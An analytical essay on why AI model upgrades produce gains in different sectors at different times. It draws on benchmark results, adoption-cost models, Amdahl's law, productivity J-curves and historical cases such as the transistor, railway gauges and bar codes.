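The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also had GPT-6.2 Astra control a simulated humanoid robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, the best result of any model in the test. That is a respectable score for a system that isn't built for robots, but a robot that fails about four times in ten is far from useful on a building site. The simulator also leaves out some of the difficulties of real materials and worn parts.

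The model did worst at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% by chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

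With only 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a result slightly under 50% is compatible with guessing. Even the original 60% is only about two standard errors above 50%. The 17-point shortfall against humans is harder to attribute to chance. The same model can thus contribute to a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades and be of little help in choosing which problem to work on next.

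### Why one upgrade becomes useful at different times

A model can improve by the same amount everywhere and still become useful in different domains at different times. Suppose a job has n steps that must all go right, and the model completes each step with probability p. If steps fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. Consider an upgrade that raises p from 95% to 99%.

| Length of job | Jobs that succeed before the upgrade | Jobs that succeed after the upgrade | Success per step needed for 80% of jobs to succeed |
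|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 86% | 97% | 92.8% |
| 20 steps | 36% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 100 steps | 0.6% | 37% | 99.8% |

Suppose firms start to rely on AI once 80% of jobs come out right. A domain with three-step jobs was then ready before the upgrade, one with 20-step jobs becomes ready because of it, and one with 100-step jobs won't be ready until a later model. If the failure rate per step also halves every six months, the three-step domain crosses the threshold about 16 months before the 20-step domain, which crosses it about 14 months before the 100-step domain. The failure rate per step is the same in every domain in this example, so the gaps come entirely from the length of the jobs.

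Domains also differ in how much reliability they need. A pharmacist, who can't take back a wrong dose, needs more of it than a marketing team that can throw away a bad draft. Under METR's curve, with β at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. The last figure is an extrapolation, since METR says that measuring horizons at 99% would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Epoch AI, a research group, also argues that a model's horizon depends strongly on the reliability a task demands. This helps explain why models with horizons of an hour or more on software tests hadn't automated much of the work that takes people ten minutes.

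Failures are only roughly independent. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance in every run, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, presumably because those tasks contained something it couldn't do.

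When failures cluster like this, trying again doesn't help much, and an upgrade may make some jobs feasible without improving others. Clustering also raises the success rate of long jobs. If a model with 95% success per step made all its mistakes in the same 5% of jobs, 95% of 20-step jobs would succeed, instead of the 36% the formula predicts. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much length lowers success, though its ordering of the domains is right if longer jobs have more places to go wrong.

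A task's length in hours can be a poor guide to the number of steps it takes. On one benchmark of questions about videos, METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, scored 82% on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos were at least 15 times the length of the clips, but METR suspects that the questions needed about the same number of steps.

### Is there one general ability behind it all?

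Another reading of the same evidence is that models have one general ability, which rises with computing power and better training and accounts for most progress on benchmarks. Domains would then differ mainly in difficulty. METR's curve has this structure, with one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty. The method is called item response theory, and examiners use it to design tests for people. Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one score per model are based on a similar idea.

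There is decent evidence for this view. In METR's comparison, time horizons were far shorter for computer use than for software but grew at a similar rate. OpenAI's internal results also fit fairly well. If success at every task length depends equally strongly on one ability, an upgrade should multiply the odds of success by the same factor for short and long tasks. Between March and October, the odds rose 2.9-fold for two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those factors are reasonably close, given that the mix of tasks may have changed.

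Even if this view is right, domains don't become ready together. If two domains progress at the same rate, one that starts two years behind reaches each level of capability two years later. The order would be predictable and the gaps roughly constant.

A strong correlation between benchmarks doesn't show that abilities improve at the same speed, however, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose that horizons for programming double every four months and horizons for handling objects double every 20 months. Ten successive models would rank in the same order on both, and a statistician would find a very strong common factor, even though programming was pulling further ahead.

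To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to test the same models on the same tasks for several years at a fixed level of reliability, and the tasks would have to include work that no program can grade. If one general ability dominates, the horizons plotted on a logarithmic scale should form parallel lines, with the lagging domains staying a constant number of months behind. If the unevenness lasts, the lines should spread apart, and the domains that no program can grade should fall further behind.

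Comparing models of the same age would also help, because it controls for the tendency of all scores to rise over time. A developer could train two copies of a model, give one extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and see whether it also got better at judging proposals or planning a building project. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

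Reversals, where a newer model does worse than earlier ones at some kind of work, would also count against a single general ability. The TASTE rerun looks like one, since GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger than earlier models on most tests, but 92 pairs are too few to be sure. On METR's evaluation-design tasks, however, newer models do better. The case for one general ability is strongest for text-based work with checkable answers, which is also what most benchmarks test. METR's comparison included few domains with short horizons, and METR couldn't say whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

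## Why do sectors with the same model gain at different times?

A high-frequency trading firm and a high-street bank can buy access to the same model on the same day, but Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng (2025), in *Decoding AI Diffusion*, expect advanced AI to take over most of the trading firm's work quickly and to change the bank more slowly and unevenly. They rated industries against a checklist of factors, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Their reasons mostly concern the firms themselves. The trading firm already runs on software, employs AI specialists and faces rivals who will use any advantage, while the bank has old computer systems, more regulation and a more cautious culture. Differences like these would delay some sectors even if a model were equally good at every kind of work.

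### From release to gain

Before staff can use a model on real work, someone has to check where the data goes, how long the supplier keeps it and who can read it. A small software company may skip most of this because the coding tool it already approved adds new models to a menu. A hospital or a defence contractor may have to repeat the review for every supplier, and sometimes for every model. Much of the work is the same for ten users as for ten thousand, so the burden is greatest for small organisations with sensitive data, such as dental practices.

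A model also needs access to the firm's records. A trading firm's prices and orders already arrive as streams of data. A retail bank may have to gather one customer's history from several systems, some of them decades old, and a builder may have half the relevant information on paper or in a subcontractor's phone. Shared interfaces make each connection cheaper to build, but they don't help when the information was never recorded.

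Someone may have to approve a use of AI and accept liability for it. An advertising agency can publish AI-written copy without outside approval and delete it if it performs poorly. A structural engineer who signs off a design remains responsible for it even if a model did the calculations. The US think tank Brookings (2026) notes in a briefing that firms often hesitate to use AI widely where errors carry legal, safety or reputational risk.

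The largest gains often require people to reorganise their work, which is harder when several firms have to change together. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe how insurers adopted the internet faster when they were integrated with their sales agents. Independent agents could sell a competitor's policy to a customer whom the insurer's website had attracted. Insurers that relied on them therefore had to renegotiate that relationship as well as adopt the same technology.

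Finally, users have to learn when the model helps. In customer support, where questions recur and workers soon find out whether an answer worked, an AI tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by more for novices. But in a trial that Brookings also cites, experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer with AI. They used tools from early 2025, which newer ones have far surpassed, so the result is little evidence of what AI can do for programmers now. It still shows that skilled people can adopt a tool before they know where it saves them time.

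Gains also tend to shrink outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Over 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks, so even the field results may overstate the gains in complicated work.

How long adoption takes depends partly on whether the steps can overlap. If security takes 2 months, data 6, approval 4, redesign 9 and learning 3, a firm that does them one after another waits 24 months. If it could do them all at once, it would wait 9. People can't learn to use a tool before they have access to it, so most firms will fall in between.

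A firm that has already organized its records and set up tests for one model can adopt the next much faster. It may only need to rerun the tests and change a setting, while a firm still organizing its records has to wait for the benefits of both models. Sectors that gained early from one upgrade will therefore tend to gain early from the next. The main exception is sectors where each new version needs its own approval.

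### When approval covers only one version

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. The maker submits evidence about a particular version, and a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission. Makers therefore often freeze the approved version and release improvements in occasional batches.

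Suppose a software maker needs two months to test a new version and the FDA takes five months to review it. Hospitals then get each improvement seven months after the maker builds it. If the software relies on a general AI model that its supplier upgrades every three months, the hospitals' version will always be at least two upgrades behind.

Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, makers have been able to agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises it, the maker can release any change that follows the plan without another submission. In the example, that would reduce the delay from seven months to two.

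These plans suit predictable changes. A maker of software that reads lung scans can plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner and state in advance how accurate the new version must be. Writing such a plan for a new general model is much harder because nobody has seen its abilities yet. The plans are therefore likely to speed up routine improvements more than the large upgrades that matter most here.

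Many hospital tasks don't fall under these rules. Software for scheduling or billing generally isn't a medical device, so a hospital could use the newest model to write to insurers and a two-year-old one to read scans. This may help explain why health care can be above the national average in the Census survey while much of its clinical work changes slowly.

### A threshold rule

Each of these steps costs money as well as time. The Economics Observatory states the basic principle, which is that firms adopt a technology only if they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. For AI, a sector adopts when:

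G − P > C + E + I

G is the yearly value of the work that the model saves or improves, and P is what the supplier charges, so the left side is the net gain from the model. C is the cost of checking its output. E is the expected cost of errors that the checks miss, which is their number multiplied by their average cost. I is the yearly cost of complementary investment, such as connecting data and retraining staff.

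The table applies the rule to four sectors. The price cut halves P. The quality upgrade halves E and reduces C by a quarter, because people can check a more reliable model less closely.

| Hypothetical sector | G | P | C | E | I | Balance now | After price cut | After quality upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | +9,000 | +11,000 | +10,500 |
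| Customer support | 12,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | +3,000 | −250 |
| Law | 14,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 | +1,750 |
| Hospital care | 12,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | −11,000 | −10,000 | −5,000 |

*Dollars per worker per year, all invented for illustration.*

Customer support would use the model heavily and can tolerate small mistakes, so the price cut makes adoption worthwhile but the quality upgrade doesn't. Law's main costs are checking and errors, so only the quality upgrade makes adoption worthwhile there. Neither change is enough for hospital care, which would still be $4,000 short with both. An improvement can therefore lead the middle sectors to adopt sooner, which reduces the average lag, without narrowing the gap between the first sector and the last.

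Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, derive a similar rule for a single task. A firm gives the task to AI if computing, review and correction together cost no more than having a person do it. If the task takes a person one hour at wage w, and reviewing and correcting the AI's work takes v hours, the firm can spend up to (1 − v) × w on computing. At a wage of $40, that is $30 if review and correction take 15 minutes and $4 if they take 54 minutes. If they take the full hour, even a free model saves nothing. This is why price cuts do little for sectors where checking the work takes about as long as doing it.

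Economists have studied the complementary changes that adoption requires more than its benefits. They call the new processes and products that users must devise "co-invention". Agrawal and colleagues reinterpret data on 86,879 US business establishments in 2000 to argue that co-invention costs alone can't explain who adopts. Firms in big cities, where technical expertise is easier to find, were more likely to adopt complicated internet systems for internal operations. But email and web browsing were more common in smaller places. These tools required little expertise, and firms there had more to gain from cheap communication with distant partners.

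Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records in cities with many health-IT workers eventually saw their costs fall, although this took several years. Hospitals without such a pool of workers, which any survey would also count as adopters, still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adopting.

The rule leaves out differences between firms and the effect of early adoption on later adoption. Firms in a sector have different costs, so adoption usually rises gradually instead of jumping when the average firm reaches the threshold. Stokey (2021) describes how early adoption can improve the technology and make it cheaper to adopt, which brings in a broader set of users.

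A firm may also wait even when adopting now would be profitable. Suppose connecting its data to the model costs $50,000 today but will cost $30,000 next year, and using the model in the meantime would bring in $15,000. The firm gains $5,000 by waiting. Fast progress in AI can therefore delay adoption in sectors with high integration costs, though a firm that fears losing customers to a rival has less reason to wait.

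### Bottlenecks and weak links

A sector that has adopted AI may still gain little, because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a job takes one day and AI does a share s of it k times faster. That part now takes s/k of a day, and the rest still takes 1 − s. The whole job speeds up by:

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how much the whole job speeds up.

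| Share of work that AI speeds up | k = 10 | k = 20 | Limit as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 10.3 times | 20 times |

An upgrade that doubles k from 10 to 20 raises the speed of the whole job by 3% in the first row, 17% in the second and 49% in the third. Three sectors could thus receive the same improvement on the same day and only one would gain much. In the first row, extending AI to another tenth of the work would help more than the upgrade. With s at 50% and k still at 10, the job would be 1.8 times as fast as without AI.

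Checking AI output can become the bottleneck. Suppose AI does 80% of a lawyer's work ten times as fast, but checking the result takes a quarter of the time that work used to take. A day's work then takes 0.20 (unchanged work) + 0.08 (work done with AI) + 0.20 (checking) = 0.48 of a day. The lawyer is 2.1 times as fast as before, compared with 3.6 times if no checking were needed.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to the economy. They call tasks weak links when each is essential, so that more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Even if every task but one could be done in infinite quantity, the remaining task would still limit output. In their models, they set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, below one. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of zero. At 0.5, the limit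 in the first row of the table would rise from 1.7 to 2.8.

Their historical estimate suggests that spreading automation to more tasks matters more than improving machines on tasks already automated. If US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital) up to 2023 would not have happened. The numbers are preliminary, and the economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

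In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link: a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates substantially only once AI has taken over the vast majority of these links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this will happen sooner than Jones allows and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The two disagree mostly about how long the remaining links will last and how much they will constrain growth.

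When a sector gains depends partly on where those links are. An architecture firm might use AI to produce plans in a day and then wait five months for planning permission, while a games studio has no such wait. The architecture firm still gains, because its staff can work on other projects in the meantime, but its clients don't get their houses much sooner.

### Why hearing aids got the transistor first

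Complementary investment can also make sectors adopt in sequence. Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, model an economy in which sectors take up a new technology one after another. Each adoption starts a two-phase cycle. In the first phase, people leave production to develop the components the sector needs, and output falls. In the second, the sector switches to the new technology and output rises. Sustained growth comes after the sequence of cycles ends.

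Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T, first demonstrated the transistor in 1947. Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, summarises findings on the order in which industries adopted it: hearing aids, radios, computers, cars and then telecommunications. It is odd that telecommunications came last, because the hope of improving it had inspired much of the work on semiconductors, according to *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of general purpose technologies and military power.

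The threshold rule helps explain this order. In 1954 a transistor cost about $20, compared with $1 for the vacuum tube it replaced. A hearing-aid wearer had good reason to pay the difference, because even one transistor made the batteries last much longer. The maker could also put it into a new model without changing anything outside the device. Portable radios gained from being smaller, and the first transistor model sold about 150,000 units. But a telephone exchange had to work with a national network of equipment built to last for decades, and AT&T didn't open its first large electronic exchange until 1965.

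The main alternative explanation is that technologies spread by contact, as infections do. In Petsas's model, the share of industries using a technology, ω, grows at the rate δω(1 − ω), where δ measures how quickly it spreads. The share follows an S-shaped curve and takes about 4.4/δ to rise from 10% to 90%, or nearly nine years at δ = 0.5 a year. All the industries in this model are alike, so it can describe the overall pace but can't explain which industry goes first. If contact mattered most, telecommunications should have been among the first adopters, since its own engineers had invented the transistor. Costs and benefits explain the order better, although contact may still affect how fast firms within an industry copy each other.

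### Electric factories

Electrification shows how much the later steps can matter. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. According to the History News Network's account of Paul David's work, owners stacked factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. A machine's position depended on the shaft as well as the work.

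The easiest way for a factory to adopt electricity was to replace its engine with one large motor and leave everything else alone. New England textile mills did this around 1900, according to Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005). Later, factories used a motor for each group of machines, and eventually one for each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them on a single floor and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that electric drive saved energy, but more importantly, it let industry get more output from its workers and equipment.

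This redesign took decades, so electricity was slow to show up in productivity statistics. An owner who bought one large motor in 1900 had adopted electricity but gained little of its eventual benefit. Giving office workers a chatbot while leaving every form, meeting and approval unchanged may be similar.

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread rather evenly across manufacturing, while computers did not. By 1975, computers and software were more than 5% of the capital stock in six of the 62 sectors they studied, while some others adopted little until after 1985. This may be because all factories needed to turn machinery, whereas each sector needed its own software. But the electricity data cover only 15 manufacturing industries and the computer data cover much more of the economy, so a wider sample would probably have made electricity look less even.

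### The productivity J-curve

Like the profits that Yu and colleagues studied, measured productivity can follow a J-curve when a firm reorganises around a new technology. Suppose 100 workers each make 10 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the process. Output falls from 1,000 units to 900, and output per worker falls by 10%, because the redesign doesn't count as output in the statistics. If the new process then lets each of the 100 workers make 12 units a year, output per worker is 20% higher than at the start.

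*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of it in US manufacturing, using Census data for 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity in the short run. Their stocks of half-finished goods and spending on robots also rose, which suggests real disruption and not only a measurement artifact. For plants on the edge of adopting, the estimated loss was about 44%. The researchers don't consider that figure representative, but large losses among these plants fit the threshold rule, since they have the least to gain.

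Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from giving up structured management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster on average, and labour productivity growth was about 2% higher among younger plants that used more AI. This comparison leaves out plants that closed, so it may make the recovery look better than it was. The data were also collected before generative AI, which needs less equipment than the machine vision and forecasting systems that factories were installing then.

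*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent survey, which asked nearly 750 US financial executives at the end of 2025 how AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment. Their answers implied that AI had raised labour productivity by about 0.8% in high-skill services and finance, and by 0.4% in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction. For 2026, executives in high-skill services and finance expected a gain of more than 2%, while executives overall expected the effect to roughly double. If these forecasts were right, the leading sectors moved further ahead in 2026.

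The executives' direct estimate of the productivity gain in 2025 was higher, averaging 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue may lag behind real improvements, as the J-curve would predict. But executives who have just paid for a technology may also overestimate what it has done for them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

National statistics are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve, estimated US productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7% and argued that the economy was entering a "harvest phase". Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. Brookings notes that in early 2026 the US government revised its count of jobs in March 2025 down by 898,000, or about 0.6% of all payroll jobs. This raises measured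 productivity, because fewer workers produced the same output. The revision is about as large as the gains that executives' answers implied for AI, so one good year is weak evidence that the upward part of the curve has begun.

### Does AI need less complementary investment than electricity did?

There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. It runs on computers and phones that people already own, so nobody has to rewire a building to use it. Small firms can buy a subscription instead of hiring specialists. In Singapore, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, which Brookings attributes largely to accessible generative AI tools. Unlike a dynamo, AI can also do some of the integration itself, by writing the code that connects it to a firm's records, converting old files and drafting training material.

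In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, little of the productivity gain came from firms having more capital per worker. This shows that firms need little new equipment, but not that they need little complementary investment, because the most important kinds often don't appear as capital. When staff spend a month learning a tool or rewriting procedures, the cost is recorded as ordinary wages. Of the firms that had not invested in AI, 36% said their workforce wasn't yet trained to use it, and 42% considered the technology too immature.

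AI is also better at some parts of the integration than others. It can write a connection to a hospital's database, but it can't accept liability for a diagnosis or make two departments agree on a new division of work. OpenAI's own agents had a 25% success rate at writing model-serving code, which suggests that even the technical part isn't fully automatic.

The bottleneck formula applies to the lag itself. Suppose AI makes the work of connecting data ten times faster and changes nothing else.

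| Hypothetical delay in months | Online retailer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | 1 | 3 |
| Connecting data | 6 | 6 |
| Approval | 0 | 12 |
| Redesigning work | 2 | 9 |
| Learning | 1 | 3 |
| Total before | 10 | 33 |
| Total with faster connection | 4.6 | 27.6 |

*All figures are invented, and the steps are assumed to happen one after another.*

The retailer gains in less than half the time, while the hospital's wait falls by only a sixth. The average wait drops from 21.5 months to 16.1, but the two sectors are still 23 months apart. If the hospital's old records had taken 12 months to connect instead of 6, the gap would have narrowed from 29 months to 23.6. AI that integrates itself will bring sectors closer together only if the slow sectors are slow mainly because of technical work, as may well be true of retail banks with old computer systems. Where the delay comes mostly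 from approval, liability and reorganisation, as it does in much of medicine, AI is likely to shorten the average wait more than it narrows the gap.

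## How do shared standards change the speed of an upgrade?

A shared technical standard mainly shortens the work of connecting an organization's data to a model, which took six months each for the online retailer and the hospital in the example. Suppose a group of companies uses five AI models and 40 business systems, such as accounts, stock control and patient records. If every model has to work with every system and each pair needs its own connector, programmers must build 5 × 40 = 200 connectors. If everyone follows one interface, each model and each system needs only one adapter, so programmers must build 5 + 40 = 45 adapters.

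The standard makes the most difference when a new model arrives. Connecting a sixth model to all 40 systems takes 40 more connectors without the standard, but only one adapter with it. If programmers finish one connector or adapter a week, then without the standard the first system gets the new model after one week and the last after 40, with an average wait of 20.5 weeks. With the standard, all 40 systems can use the model after one week.

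With only one model, a shared standard would save nothing, since 41 adapters would replace 40 connectors. When a firm upgrades to a new model from its current supplier, the interface normally stays the same, so the firm needs no new connectors with or without the standard. A shared standard therefore matters most when the best new model comes from a different supplier.

This arithmetic assumes that every system already has its adapter. The table shows what happens to the retailer and the hospital if a standard cuts the connection work from six months to one month, but only for those that use it.

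| Who uses the standard | Online retailer | Hospital | Average lag | Spread of lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 33 | 21.5 | 23 |
| Both | 5 | 28 | 16.5 | 23 |
| Retailer only | 5 | 33 | 19 | 28 |
| Hospital only | 10 | 28 | 19 | 18 |

*All figures are in months and invented for illustration.*

If both use the standard, they gain sooner but stay 23 months apart, as they do when AI speeds up the connection work for both. If only the retailer uses it, the average still falls but the gap widens. This pattern is likely in a standard's early years, because sectors with modern software usually find a new standard easiest to adopt.

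### Why users may keep an old standard

A better standard doesn't always replace a worse one, because its value to each user depends on who else has it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analysed such network effects. Some are direct, as when a telephone becomes more valuable because more people have one. Others are indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software, which benefits all its owners.

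In their model, a customer is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is the value of the product by itself and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network of y users. Customers have to buy before they know how big the network will be, so what they will pay depends on the y they expect. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate.

Expectations can also keep everyone on an old standard. Suppose a clinic and a laboratory exchange test results in an old format, though a new format would suit both better. The table shows what each gains per year, in thousands of dollars, with the clinic's figure first.

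| | Laboratory keeps old format | Laboratory switches |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic keeps old format | 5, 5 | 3, 2 |
| Clinic switches | 2, 3 | 8, 8 |

If the clinic and the laboratory both switch, each gains 8 and neither wants to go back. If both keep the old format, each gains 5, and neither wants to switch alone because its gain would drop to 2. Both outcomes are therefore stable. If the laboratory switches with probability p, the clinic can expect to gain 2 + 6p from switching and 5 − 2p from staying, so it should switch only if p is above 37.5%.

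Switching is harder to coordinate with several partners than with one. Suppose the clinic gains from switching only if all five of its partners switch, and each is 80% likely to do so independently. The chance that all five switch is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the clinic keeps the old format. This is one reason an industry made up of many small firms can stay on an old format.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called the problem excess inertia in 1985. In their model, firms switch when they know they all prefer the new standard, but inertia appears when each firm is unsure how keen the others are. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they added that when a transition has to be gradual, the earliest users bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible. They also described the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which users rush to a new standard and strand those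 who still depend on the old one.

Inertia delays an AI upgrade when the old standard doesn't support what the new model can do. For example, an interface designed for one question and one answer is a poor fit for an agent that works for hours and needs permission partway through.

Some economists doubt that inertia is common. Margolis, who wrote some of the best-known criticism of this theory with Stan Liebowitz, objects that economists are so taken with new technologies that they treat them as entirely different from ordinary goods, whose problems markets have already solved. In the example, a company that owns the new format could promise $4,000 to anyone who switches and is left alone. Switching alone would then bring $6,000 instead of $2,000, so both would switch whatever each expected the other to do, and the company would never have to pay. This works only if someone owns the standard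 or profits enough from it to make the promise, and an open standard may have no such backer.

Suppliers may also prefer to stay incompatible. Suppose one supplier's product has 60 million users and its rival's has 20 million. Making the two compatible would quadruple the network for the rival's customers but enlarge it by only a third for the leader's customers. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would raise the total benefit to firms and customers.

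### Two days in 1886

By the early 1880s, nearly all US railways outside the South had rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart. Most Southern railways used 5 feet, so trains couldn't run straight through. Railways usually lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped the wheel assembly underneath. Cars with mismatched wheels damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

No single railway could easily fix this. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) models two connecting railways, one at the border and one further south. If only the border railway converts, the break in gauge moves down the line, and if only the interior railway converts, freight has to change wheels twice. As with the clinic and the laboratory, the two stable outcomes are that both convert or neither does.

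The railways that solved the problem already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates. Its members decided in July 1885 to convert, and in February 1886 they committed to a date. Starting on 31 May, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. The new width of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the national standard for trains to pass freely. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

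Gross compared rail and steamship freight on 52 routes from Northern ports to Southern cities. The railways' share rose from 40% to 56% on the shorter routes, where changing wheels had been a larger part of the cost, but didn't change significantly on the longer ones. The cartel kept its prices up, however, and total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. This comparison would not show a rise common to all routes, though shippers had little reason to send more when the price was the same.

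The railways seem to have kept most of the benefit. Around the time of the change, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the largest Southern railway, rose 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's movement.

Gross argues that the cartel gave the railways a place to plan together, and that its fixed prices let them recover the cost of converting by keeping gains that competition would have forced them to pass on as lower rates. He accepts that the South might eventually have converted anyway, though perhaps later and more slowly. That is plausible, since two large lines had already converted on their own in 1881 and 1885.

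The railways converted at nearly the same time, with about as small a spread as any technology has achieved. But the South had lagged behind the rest of the country for years before that, and customers got faster rail service at the same price. A standard can therefore get users to upgrade together without giving them much of the gain.

### The bar code's slow start

Grocers were interested in automatic checkouts early on, but they lacked a standard product code for scanners to read. The Richmond Fed recounts that the supermarket chain Stop & Shop and the manufacturer Sylvania tested one kind of scanner, while RCA approached the grocer Kroger about another.

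A committee of food manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers designed a shared barcode standard in the early 1970s. Basker and Simcoe (2020) explain in *Upstream, Downstream* that manufacturers took part even though they expected retailers to get most of the benefit, partly because they feared that each large chain would otherwise demand its own symbols.

Agreeing on a shared bar code wasn't enough to get it into use, because manufacturers had no use for bar codes until shops had scanners, and shops had no use for scanners until most products had bar codes. The code's administrators thought the system would become self-sustaining once 75% of grocery labels had a bar code and 8,000 supermarkets had scanners.

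The manufacturers adopted bar codes first because their part was cheaper. They paid between a few hundred dollars and a little over $10,000 to register, plus the cost of new labels, while an early scanning system for a large supermarket cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars. By 1976, 4,412 manufacturers had registered, but there were only 78 scanner installations. More than 90% of grocery products had bar codes by 1980. Shops began to install scanners faster around 1981, and by 1984 there were about 10,000 installations, or only 8% of US grocery stores.

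By 1975, food manufacturers with about 60% of the industry's jobs had registered. In clothing, furniture, textiles and electronics, registrations began to grow only in the early 1980s, as general retailers took up scanning. Kmart required its clothing suppliers to use bar codes from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987. The standard was open to all these industries from early on, but each had to wait until its own customers were ready to use it.

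Basker and Simcoe estimated the network effect using data on about 779,000 manufacturing firms. They looked at manufacturers in other industries that sold through the same kinds of shop, and measured what share had registered. When this share was one standard deviation higher, a firm's chance of registering in a given year roughly doubled, from 0.34% to 0.67%. Controlling for differences between industries reduced the estimated effect by about 30%.

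Registrations by nearby firms had almost no effect, which makes it less likely that firms were simply copying each other. The data don't show when a firm began printing bar codes on its products, so they measure adoption rather than what firms gained from it.

### Interfaces that suppliers copy

Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) describes four ways products become compatible. Users can choose independently and happen to converge on one technology, a standards body can negotiate an agreement, or everyone can follow a leader. In the fourth way, the products stay different, and either converters connect them or users support several at once, which economists call multi-homing. The bar code came from negotiation, and the Southern railways' steam hoists were converters.

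Programming interfaces for AI models have mostly followed OpenAI's, which accepts a list of messages and the name of a model, and returns the reply in a fixed layout. Google, DeepSeek and many programs for running downloadable models also accept requests in OpenAI's format. A firm can therefore often try another provider's model by changing a web address, an access key and a model name.

Two models that accept requests in the same format may still respond differently to the same instructions, and suppliers differ in features such as how a model calls other software. A firm that relies on those features has to adjust its program, and any careful firm has to repeat its tests. A shared format therefore shortens the time needed to start testing a new model much more than the time needed to confirm that it works reliably.

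In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI systems would become standardised enough to share what they had learned. Today's standards connect a model to other software but don't transfer one model's skills to another.

### The Model Context Protocol

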